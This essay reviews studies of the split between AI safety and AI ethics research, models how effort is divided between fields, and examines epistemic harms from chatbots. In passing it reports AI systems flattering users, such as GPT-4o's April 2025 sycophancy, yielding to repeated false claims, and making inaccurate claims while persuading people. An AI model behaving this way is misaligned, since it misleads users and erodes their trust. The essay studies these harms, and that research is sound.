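Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched a safety or ethics keyword and that a language model then classified as mainly about one of the two subjects. They counted papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They labeled each author based on the papers that author had written.

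The researchers then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of the links, 83.1% joined people from the same field, a share known as homophily. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been about 51%, because the two fields are of similar size.

Some of that difference comes from how authors are labeled. Suppose two doctoral students have written three papers together on fairness and nothing else. Their labels come from the same papers, so they always match, and the link between the students counts as evidence that researchers stick to their own field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in match, so the comparison doesn't correct for it. A better test would label each coauthor only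 by papers written with other people.

The fields also overlap more than the 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% pure safety and 22% pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but that can't be quite right. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author had written a paper together, its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation seems to have assigned to one side or the other. However, a single phrase could be enough to make an author mixed, because "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics one.

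Roytburg and Miller also measured brokerage, or how much the contact between two groups depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile.

But well-connected people are on many of the shortest paths in any network. To account for this, the researchers used null models, which are copies of the network with one feature randomized. When they kept every link and shuffled only the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths, so the actual division between the two fields added only about 5 points. When they randomized the links but kept each person's number of connections, the figure fell to 38.3%. Co-authorship in this network is therefore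 unusually centralized, but that would be true however the authors were divided into two groups.

When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network and in both null models, so the fragility isn't specific to safety and ethics either.

Distances between researchers in the network suggest a real but modest gap between safety and ethics. Within three steps, 1.8% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 4.1% of pairs of safety researchers and 2.3% of pairs of ethics researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, which is less than the 21.5% expected with shuffled field labels but more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average pair within a field was no longer statistically significant.

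### What the labels decide in advance

The keyword lists cause a more serious problem for epistemic harms. Roytburg and Miller put misinformation, disinformation, deepfakes and political polarization on the ethics list, and truthfulness, honesty, AI deception and strategic manipulation on the safety list. A paper about chatbots that repeat false vaccine claims would tend to count as ethics research if its abstract calls the claims misinformation, and as safety research if it calls the chatbot untruthful. The lists may well reflect how people in each field write, since Roytburg and Miller drew them up from surveys of the two literatures. But a study that sorts papers this way can't also show that the two fields study different epistemic harms.

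The safety label is also very broad. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) matched 4,317 of these papers to a new classification whose narrower definition of safety covers work on highly capable systems and on risks such as misuse and loss of control. Under it, 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics were still ethics, but only 27% of those they had labeled safety were still safety. Most of the other papers they had labeled safety were about the reliability of narrower systems or about general machine learning. The 83.1% therefore partly reflects a gap between ethics researchers and people who, for example, make image classifiers handle noisy data.

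### Who discusses whose ideas

Researchers can learn from each other without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore examined the content of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers collected up to July 2025. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high and combining the two scales gives four modes of engagement. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text the researchers couldn't get.

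| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

In radical confrontation, researchers reject the other field's approach, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume that AI works better than it often does today. In compartmentalized coexistence, they address concerns from both fields but avoid the points where the fields disagree. In critical bridging, they state the disagreements openly and look for problems both fields can work on. Confrontation was rare in both fields, but ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.5% versus 0.3%).

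Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but this includes papers that cite the other field only in passing, as about 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores don't measure intent. A researcher who has found a new way to spot outliers in data may have had no reason to mention AI ethics. It would help to know how often papers in other neighboring fields, such as economics and sociology, discuss each other's positions, but the study doesn't make this comparison.

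The scores are also rather rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the judge by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement and the raters agree on 80%, kappa is 0.5, because 80% is halfway from 60% to 100%. The first comparison gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the judge's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Those higher figures deserve less weight because the human scores were no longer independent of the judge's.

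Errors of this size probably don't change the overall finding. The other 100 papers in the check were a random sample of the disengaged ones. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, the error rate among disengaged papers could still be as high as about 3%. In that case, about 100 more papers would belong in the rarer modes, but more than 92% would still be disengaged.

Papers that engage with the other field's positions are often about human values, such as whose values a system should follow. About 31% of these 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust to attack, which is the subject of 20% of the disengaged papers.

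Only six papers in the rarer modes address what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call collective safety. The term concerns the risk that AI systems which are safe individually can still collude or share a weakness, not what the public knows. But the hospital drug committee also fails because of a shared weakness.

Some signs suggest that the fields are moving closer. The titles and abstracts of their papers have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be partly because researchers use AI to write, which makes scientific prose more uniform.

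### One harm on two lists

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also drew up a list of risks for each field, and one of them assigned up to three risks to every paper from its title and abstract. These are some of the risks closest to epistemic harm:

| Risk | Field's list | Times assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting AI too much or too little | Ethics | 105 |
| Erosion of communities' shared knowledge | Ethics | 85 |
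| Polarization and echo chambers | Ethics | 19 |
| Deskilling and over-automation | Ethics | 9 |
| Hallucination | Safety | 48 |
| Sycophancy | Safety | 5 |

The vaccine case involves a risk from each list. The chatbot's growing tendency to agree is a safety risk and the parent's misplaced trust is an ethics risk, but each made the other worse.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven risks that both fields work on, among them opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. None is mainly about what users or the public come to believe. Research on explaining a model's decisions comes closest, because researchers in both fields want explanations that lead users to trust a system only as much as it deserves.

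Some of the numbers in the table are surprisingly small. Bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, but deskilling came up only nine times and sycophancy five. The counts are approximate, since nobody independently checked the sorting, and they exclude anything published after July 2025. Still, hardly anyone in either collection had made sycophancy or deskilling a main subject by then, so poor communication between two active groups of researchers doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

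### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared organizations instead of fields. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI released between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It credited each organization by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

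They then searched titles and abstracts for keywords. The "misinformation" category also included disinformation, spam and phishing. The "behavioral" category covered sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole in the goal it was trained on. The percentages here are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
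| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Behavioral | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Strauss and colleagues attribute the low corporate numbers largely to commercial motives. Companies are in the best position to see how their products affect people, but publishing their findings could drive away customers or help someone sue them. The researchers also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which draws attention to dangers in the model itself rather than in how people use it.

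The commercial explanation fits the numbers for misinformation, where companies published at about a third of the universities' rate, but not those for behavioral topics. Research on persuasion and sycophancy ought to be at least as awkward for a company that sells a chatbot, yet the two rates were practically equal. Universities don't sell chatbots, so something else must have kept their rate low. One possible reason is that outside researchers can't see the records of how people use these systems, a problem Strauss and colleagues themselves describe. The few company papers on behavioral topics also averaged about eight times as many citations as the university papers.

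The keywords make all of these counts uncertain. Phishing is mostly a way to steal passwords, and reward hacking need not involve users. A paper on overreliance or deskilling would count as behavioral only if its title or abstract also contained one of the keywords.

### What counts as harm, and as evidence

Silva mainly argues that AI safety researchers claim to protect humanity but leave harm to Black people outside the field's scope. To test this, Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. None of the safety papers named Black communities.

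Safety and ethics research also differ in how they discuss harm in general. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and 37% of safety abstracts mentioned no harm at all. Safety researchers mostly described what the model does, using words such as "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", while ethics researchers used words such as "bias", "fairness" and "groups".

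The gap in mentions of harm is partly a matter of definition, since Silva defines ethics research as research on harms to people and groups. The types of evidence depend less on that definition:

| Evidence in the abstract | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |

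Only about one in ten ethics papers used data from participants, about nine times the rate in safety papers. A study that followed parents through six weeks of using a chatbot would be unusual in either field.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to separate conferences, a common explanation that Silva's figures also complicate. Safety papers rarely appeared at the ethics conferences, but 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at the same seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where many of these researchers could have met.

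Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who studied modes of engagement, had earlier come to a more generous view of the safety field. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that they had found by November 2023, to see whether the field was as focused on existential risk as people often assume. They found eight types of risk. The largest group of papers was about noisy data and unusual inputs, and other large groups covered systems that are hard to monitor and systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest type, undesirable behavior, included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in areas such as aviation and medicine.

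This breadth is mostly technical, though. None of the eight types is about AI's effects on people's beliefs. The search also favored technical work, because it looked for words starting with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is common in papers on image classification. So the field can study many kinds of faults and still be narrow in the way Silva describes.

Both studies suggest that a preoccupation with catastrophe isn't the only reason safety research leaves out epistemic harms, though this wasn't the aim of either. Under Silva's narrower definition of safety, only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about keeping control of AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most published safety research therefore seems to be about more ordinary technical faults, which researchers can study by testing a model. This fits the earlier evidence that safety researchers favor problems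 they can score from a model's answers. The pattern is less certain for the leading AI companies, which release a lot of their safety work as preprints and reports, which Silva didn't count.

### Where disinformation and HCI research fit in

None of these studies measures disinformation research or HCI as a field of its own, and they include work from either only where it overlaps with another field. Silva counts 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse as ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "human-computer interaction harms" under ethics. The co-authorship network doesn't cover the CHI conference, so it leaves out anyone who studies overreliance and publishes only there. It also leaves out political scientists who publish only in communication journals.

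Technical safety could therefore be closer to these two fields than to ethics, or further from them. About 24 safety papers in six years, or 1.1%, had data from participants. This is a rough measure of the distance from HCI, and few safety researchers seem to have been using that field's main method. The counts include no comparable measure for disinformation studies. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues linked misinformation papers by shared authors, but only to study connections within that literature.

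A study of all four fields could label researchers by where they publish, which would avoid the problem with keywords. It would also need to include journals, since much disinformation research appears there. It should count citations as well as co-authorship, because a safety researcher can use what psychologists know about corrections and warnings without writing a paper with a psychologist.

### The case for bridging the fields

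Roytburg and Miller propose three ways to merge safety and ethics into one discipline. Researchers could build shared benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Conferences could hold joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Each field could also use the other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help an auditor find the source of a bias. Ethics researchers' experience in consulting the people a system affects could help safety researchers decide which human values to train for.

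Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They argue only for bridging problems, not communities or worldviews. Their most convincing point is that safeguards can interfere with each other when one group handles fairness, another handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two fit together. They cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalized groups. Silva describes several papers that found similar harms from toxicity filters and alignment training, particularly to speakers of African American English. Researchers framed and published this work as ethics, so people who build such safeguards may never have read it.

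Something similar could happen with sycophancy. Training a chatbot to hold its position when users push back would help the parent in the vaccine case. But a woman whose doctor has dismissed her pain might also push back, and she might be right. If the developer tests only for firmness, a chatbot that dismisses her too will score well. Someone who knows the research on epistemic injustice would probably think to include a case like hers, and a safety researcher would know how to build the test and retrain the model.

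Evaluation is another problem the fields could share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote ethics researchers who point out that a test of a model can't measure how the model affects people's perceptions and behavior. They also quote safety research on "probes", which are meant to tell from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true, but may pick up something else, such as whether the sentence contains a "not". In both cases, the worry is that a score doesn't measure what people think it does. A joint account of what evaluations can establish would help anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot that scores well on honesty leaves its users better informed.

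### The case for keeping them apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also give reasons not to bridge the two fields. Separate communities can pursue independent lines of research, while a forced synthesis might dilute both. Open confrontation can reveal whose evidence counts and who decides what serious research is. A researcher who wants to finish a technical project and keep its funding out of political disputes may even be sensible to ignore the other field. They accept that bridging could weaken AI governance in some contexts.

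The two groups also disagree about what is worth doing, and a joint conference won't settle that. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming, while technical researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. Researchers with these views of each other would spend a good part of any joint project arguing. The safety and ethics researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed already named lack of time as the biggest barrier to studies with human participants.

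Silva is more worried about the balance of power between the fields. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 1,213. Silva warns against using the study's results to justify absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". Research on epistemic harms faces the same danger. Safety is growing faster and relies on automated metrics in 94% of its papers, so a joint project on misinformation could easily become a benchmark with no human participants. The misinformation project that Schmidt Sciences features as trustworthy AI research involves testing models, and may already be a step in that direction.

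These objections are stronger against merging the fields than against working on a shared problem. The researchers who design the test for pushback can keep publishing in their own fields, by their own standards, and can say openly where they disagree. But the argument for bridging the fields rests on examples, not on a measured benefit. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that bridge the fields but didn't test whether those papers did more to prevent harm than the 3,373 disengaged ones.

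## When is it efficient to split research between fields?

Nobody has measured what joint work between AI fields achieves, so theory is the best available guide. Philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to study how a community should divide its research, and sociologists have studied why some research never gets done.

### Why researchers shouldn't all choose the best approach

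Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have worked for this molecule, so the community never learns the structure, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

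An example with invented numbers shows how much this can reduce the chance of success. Suppose that with unlimited effort, X-rays have a 60% chance of working and model-building has a 30% chance, and that at most one of them will work. Suppose also that n people working on a method achieve 1 − e^(−0.1n) of its potential, which has the form of one of Kitcher's formulas. The first 20 people achieve 86% of the potential, so the next 80 can add little. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, their chance of success is 60%, but if 53 use X-rays and 47 build models, it is 89%.

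Kitcher points out that vanity can help here. Suppose the chemists mainly want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A crowded method is then less attractive because more people share the chance of winning. With these numbers, the chemists would settle at 68 on X-rays and 32 on models, and their chance of success would be within one percentage point of the best possible.

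Continental drift is a real example. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extends this reasoning to the priority rule, which gives credit only to the first person to make a discovery. Strevens argues that the rule directs effort efficiently when a second discovery of the same thing adds little, as is often the case in science.

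The rule works less well where repeating a study is valuable. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that it discourages researchers from repeating each other's experiments. He cites the company Amgen, which tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers in cancer research and succeeded with only 11% of them. The papers it could not reproduce had been cited about as often as the others. Research on how AI affects people's beliefs needs frequent repetition because developers replace their models so often. A reward for being first gives researchers little reason to repeat studies. The rule is also milder in practice than Strevens assumes. Stein (2021) found, in an economics thesis, that teams beaten to a result received only 20% fewer citations.

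Credit also depends on who hears about a result. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* describes how Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and became known for it. Hermann and Bell were writing about the same subject, but a researcher whose best result matters mainly to another field may get even less credit, because those who decide on hiring and promotion in the researcher's own field may never read it.

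### Do unconventional researchers make others more productive?

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated researchers exploring a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square was a possible approach to a topic, and two hills marked the approaches that would produce important results. "Followers" moved toward squares that others had already explored, while "mavericks" avoided them. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the valuable squares, whereas 400 mavericks explored 90%. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the group's share to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that a mixed community is probably best because mavericks cost more to support.

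That conclusion came largely from a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the code let followers move to an explored square that was only as good as their own, when it should have been better. As a result, most followers moved back and forth between two worthless squares. With the error fixed, adding mavericks did not help the followers, and all of the improvement came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

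Alexander and colleagues also distinguish between working on different things and having different ways of choosing what to work on. Kitcher's and Strevens's reasons for working on different things still hold despite the criticism. The benefits of having different ways of choosing are less certain, although *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma 2015) presents another model in which followers and mavericks benefit from each other, with one restriction. There is therefore a fairly good argument for having different groups in the AI fields cover different problems. There is much less reason to expect that a few ethics researchers at a safety conference would make everyone else there more productive.

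### Research that nobody does

These models assume that someone has already thought of the options. Sociologists have studied why some questions never become options. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title term for research that is left unfunded, unfinished or ignored, although social movements or civil society groups often consider it worth doing. Frickel and colleagues think these gaps arise systematically from the way governments, companies and social movements influence research.

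For example, mainstream medical research long neglected rare diseases, until patients' associations got doctors and politicians to pay attention, according to *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*. The paper notes that research often goes undone because it would be unprofitable or too expensive.

Researchers sometimes decide that a subject is outside their field. In the late 1990s the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that poverty was not a concern for epidemiology as a science, though he thought epidemiologists should care about it as people. *Social sciences research in neglected tropical diseases 2*, which describes the dispute, found few social scientists working on these diseases and suggests that they may have seen the diseases as outside their field too. If so, each group had a defensible view of its own field, but hardly anyone was studying how poverty and infection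 interact.

This kind of neglect can be unintentional. *Ecology's inattention to the city* distinguishes strategic ignorance, which serves somebody's interests, from inadvertent ignorance, which is a side effect of choosing to study something else. The neglect in the safety agendas seems mostly inadvertent, since their writers chose problems they could measure by testing a model.

Undone science on epistemic harms may be unusually hard to correct. People with a rare disease know they are ill and can organize, but the parent in the vaccine case doesn't know anything is wrong. So the outside pressure that helped with rare diseases will probably be weaker here, and will have to come from people who study the harm rather than those who suffer it.

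### A model of two fields

Kitcher's chemists choose between rival methods, and only one has to work. But many epistemic harms are joint problems, which require skills, data or access from more than one field to solve. Kitcher mentions that a similar allocation problem arises between fields, and that the difficulty of retraining may get in the way, but he doesn't pursue it. A small model can illustrate what changes when problems are joint, though none of its numbers are estimates.

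Suppose technical safety and HCI each have 100 units of effort. Each field has its own problem, which yields 10√(effort) points of value. A field that spends all 100 units on its own problem gets 100 points, and one that spends 64 still gets 80, because later units add less. There is also a joint problem, such as building an assistant that leaves people better informed after six months of use. If safety researchers put in x units and HCI researchers put in y, the joint problem yields k√(xy) points, where k measures how much joint work is worth. If either field contributes nothing, the joint problem yields nothing.

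If both fields keep to their own problems, the total is 200. The best alternative depends on k:

| k | Best contribution from each field | Points from own problems | Points from joint problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1.25 | 36 | 160 | 45 | 205 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 150 | 250 |

Joint work raises the total only if k is above 1. When each field moves its first unit of work to the joint problem, it loses about half a point on its own problem, so together the fields lose about one point and gain k. If both fields gave 36 units to the joint problem when k was 0.8, the total would fall to about 189.

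The gain at k = 1.25 is also surprisingly small. The fields move more than a third of their effort and end up 2.5% better off. If they first have to spend more than 4 of their 100 units each on learning the other's methods and vocabulary, they would do better to stay apart. At k = 2 that limit is 25 units each. So the joint result has to be worth a good deal more than what the fields give up, and showing that they have something to offer each other isn't enough to establish that.

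Even when joint work is clearly worthwhile, neither field has a reason to start it alone. If only safety researchers move 36 units to joint work, they lose 20 points on their own problem and the joint result is still zero. Kitcher found a similar problem within a single field, where nobody gains by being the first to switch to a method that needs many people before it produces anything. He suggested that whole laboratories could switch together. A funder could do much the same between fields by paying for both halves of a project at once.

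But once one field has contributed something, the other's best response is always above zero if it values the joint result at all, because the first bit of matching effort is so productive. Suppose k is 1.25, HCI researchers put in one unit, and each field values the joint result as much as its own. The best response for safety researchers is then about 1.5 units, the best response to that from HCI is about 2.3 units, and the contributions keep rising until both reach 36.

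But if each field counts only half of the joint result as its own, the same process runs in reverse. Starting from 36 units each, one field would do best to cut its contribution to 12, the other would then cut to about 5, and the project would shrink toward nothing. With half the credit, joint work would last only if k were above 2.

Two fields may stay apart for years because joint work isn't worth doing, in which case the gap is efficient. It's also possible that nobody has taken the first step, or that somebody has but the result earned too little credit or went unseen by the other field. Too little credit or visibility is the most likely explanation when a joint problem is clearly important and a few people have already worked on it, as with overreliance on AI.

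Researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues blamed lack of time much more than career worries. This seems to count against the credit explanation, but people usually find time for work that gets them hired, so a lack of credit may be why these researchers feel short of time.

The model sets the value of working alone at zero, which is too low. HCI researchers can learn something about chatbots without help from safety researchers, so the first step should be easier than the model implies. The model also treats each field as a single decision-maker, whereas real fields consist of people who mostly choose for themselves.

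### Four conditions for an efficient split

Alexander and colleagues recall Adam Smith's pin factory, where one worker drew the wire, another cut it and another made the heads. Ten people dividing the work this way made more than 12 pounds of pins a day, while one person working alone might have made 20 pins. Dividing the work required someone to do each step, a way to get half-made pins to the next worker, the right tools for each worker, and a plan for days when the head-maker was ill. Research on a joint problem has similar requirements.

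Splitting research between fields is efficient only if the fields together cover the whole problem. To check this, we could list every step in dealing with a harm, from noticing it to confirming that a fix worked, and look for steps nobody is working on. A claim to have found such a gap is always open to correction. *Ecology's inattention to the city* notes that a subject can be called missing only from a particular body of writing. A supposed gap could turn out to be covered by a substantial research program in, say, education journals that we hadn't searched.

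For the split to be efficient, results also have to pass between the fields quickly enough to be useful. Low rates of co-authorship or citation are only weak evidence that results don't pass between them. Better evidence would be a team that repeats an error another field had already documented, or a standard test that stays the same for years after a published finding should have changed it. A result that takes five years to reach another field is not much use if the systems it describes are replaced after a year.

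For a split between fields to be efficient, each field has to be able to act on its part. HCI researchers, for example, can't retrain a company's closed model. One sign of this problem would be a field repeatedly making well-supported recommendations to the same company or agency without effect. Another is that researchers can't get the data they need to find out whether they are right.

Finally, the arrangement has to keep working if one field leaves. In the model, if k is 1.25 and HCI researchers return to their own problem, they get 100 points while safety researchers are left with 80 and a worthless half of a joint project. The total of 180 is lower than if they had never cooperated. Joint work is therefore worthwhile at k = 1.25 only if the chance of a partner pulling out is below 20%, and at k = 2 only if it is below 50%. The arrangement fails this test if a team, funder or source of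 data disappears and nobody else takes over the work. Some duplication protects against this, so the fields' work should probably overlap somewhat.

A split could meet all four conditions and still be inefficient, for instance if one person has to do the work of fifty. But if it fails any of them, adding researchers to the existing fields won't help much.

### The case for specialization

In 2016 few people were working on how to keep highly capable AI systems under control, and no other field was likely to take up the problem. They had good reason to stay focused on it together. In Kitcher's other formula, progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of people. If an approach needs 100 people to reach its full potential, 50 people achieve half of it, but two groups of 25 working on separate approaches achieve only about 16% each. A small safety field split between misalignment and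 misinformation might have achieved little on either. On misinformation, its members would also have been beginners competing with psychologists and political scientists who already knew how to run the studies.

Researchers also think more efficiently within narrow fields. *What makes interdisciplinarity difficult?* suggests that scientific practices may be specific to a domain because this keeps complex problems manageable. Safety researchers who share benchmarks, software and definitions can test an idea in a week and know what the result means. If they had to agree with sociologists on what counts as harm before each experiment, they would run fewer experiments. Reijula, Kuorikoski and MacLeod similarly find that typical forms of interdisciplinary work are unlikely to produce the best solutions to complex problems in a short time, and can make researchers more conservative in their methods.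 These are serious drawbacks when the technology changes every few months.

Specialized work can also be useful to other fields later. Safety researchers learned how to test a model's honesty on thousands of questions and how to change its behavior through post-training. Anyone who wants to fix a sycophantic chatbot now needs both skills, and might not have them if safety researchers had spent those years surveying newspaper readers.

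Perhaps the best argument for having kept the fields apart is that the joint problem hardly existed yet. A study in 2016 of how six months with a chatbot affects people's beliefs would have been hard to run, because few if any chatbots could hold people's interest for that long. In the model, k was probably below 1, so keeping the fields apart was the right choice.

This is a convincing defense of what safety researchers did until about 2022, but a much weaker one of what they have done since, when hundreds of millions of people began to use assistants that could hold long conversations. That must have raised the value of joint work considerably, though nobody knows by how much. But it did not change the incentives, because a field that moved toward the other on its own would still have gained little. Two fields that were right to separate can therefore stay separate long after separation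 has stopped making sense, even if nobody has made a mistake.

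## Which epistemic harms of capable systems does no field own?

A harm can attract a lot of research and still have no owner. Four questions help to tell whether anyone owns it:

1. Who can measure the harm?
2. Who has the data?
3. Who can change the system?
4. Who answers for the result?

A harm is unowned when no field or institution, alone or with others, can measure it, keep records of it, fix its cause and answer to its victims. The harm from faulty car brakes, for example, is owned. Crash investigators can measure it, police and insurers have the records, and the manufacturer can redesign the brakes and has to face the victims in court. No single body does all four jobs, but each knows who does the others.

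### Sycophancy, a harm that found an owner

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, and posted screenshots of it endorsing obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release, and it promised to start doing so.

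Sycophancy was easy to own partly because researchers can measure it from a model's replies. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which researchers kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the responses affirmed it. A developer can retrain a model that scores 12.3% and check whether the rate falls. Anyone could also recognize the April 2025 failure from one screenshot, and OpenAI could fix it because it controlled the model.

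A property of the model is also convenient for HCI researchers to study, because they can vary it and observe the effects on people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those assigned an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

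Hardly any of the safety and ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted were about sycophancy, so the amount of research doesn't explain why it has an owner. The sycophancy that OpenAI quickly fixed was also unusually obvious. The chatbot in the vaccine case gave in gradually over six weeks, and a screenshot of any one reply would have caused no outcry.

### Conversational persuasion

Some of the best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared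 their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed about 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points, and among models that companies had post-trained themselves, size was not reliably linked to persuasion. Post-training made a bigger difference. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most, and the chatbot then sent that reply. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

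Prompting also made the model more persuasive. The researchers tried eight strategies, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

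The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers rated 81% of the 466,769 claims they checked as accurate, but that share fell as the models became more persuasive.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
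| Prompting for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

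The first row of the table contrasts with the case of sycophancy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o came out a month before the sycophantic version. When asked to persuade, it was much more persuasive than its predecessor and much less accurate, but this caused no comparable outcry. Nobody could have seen the change in a screenshot, because detecting it took thousands of participants and a large fact-checking effort.

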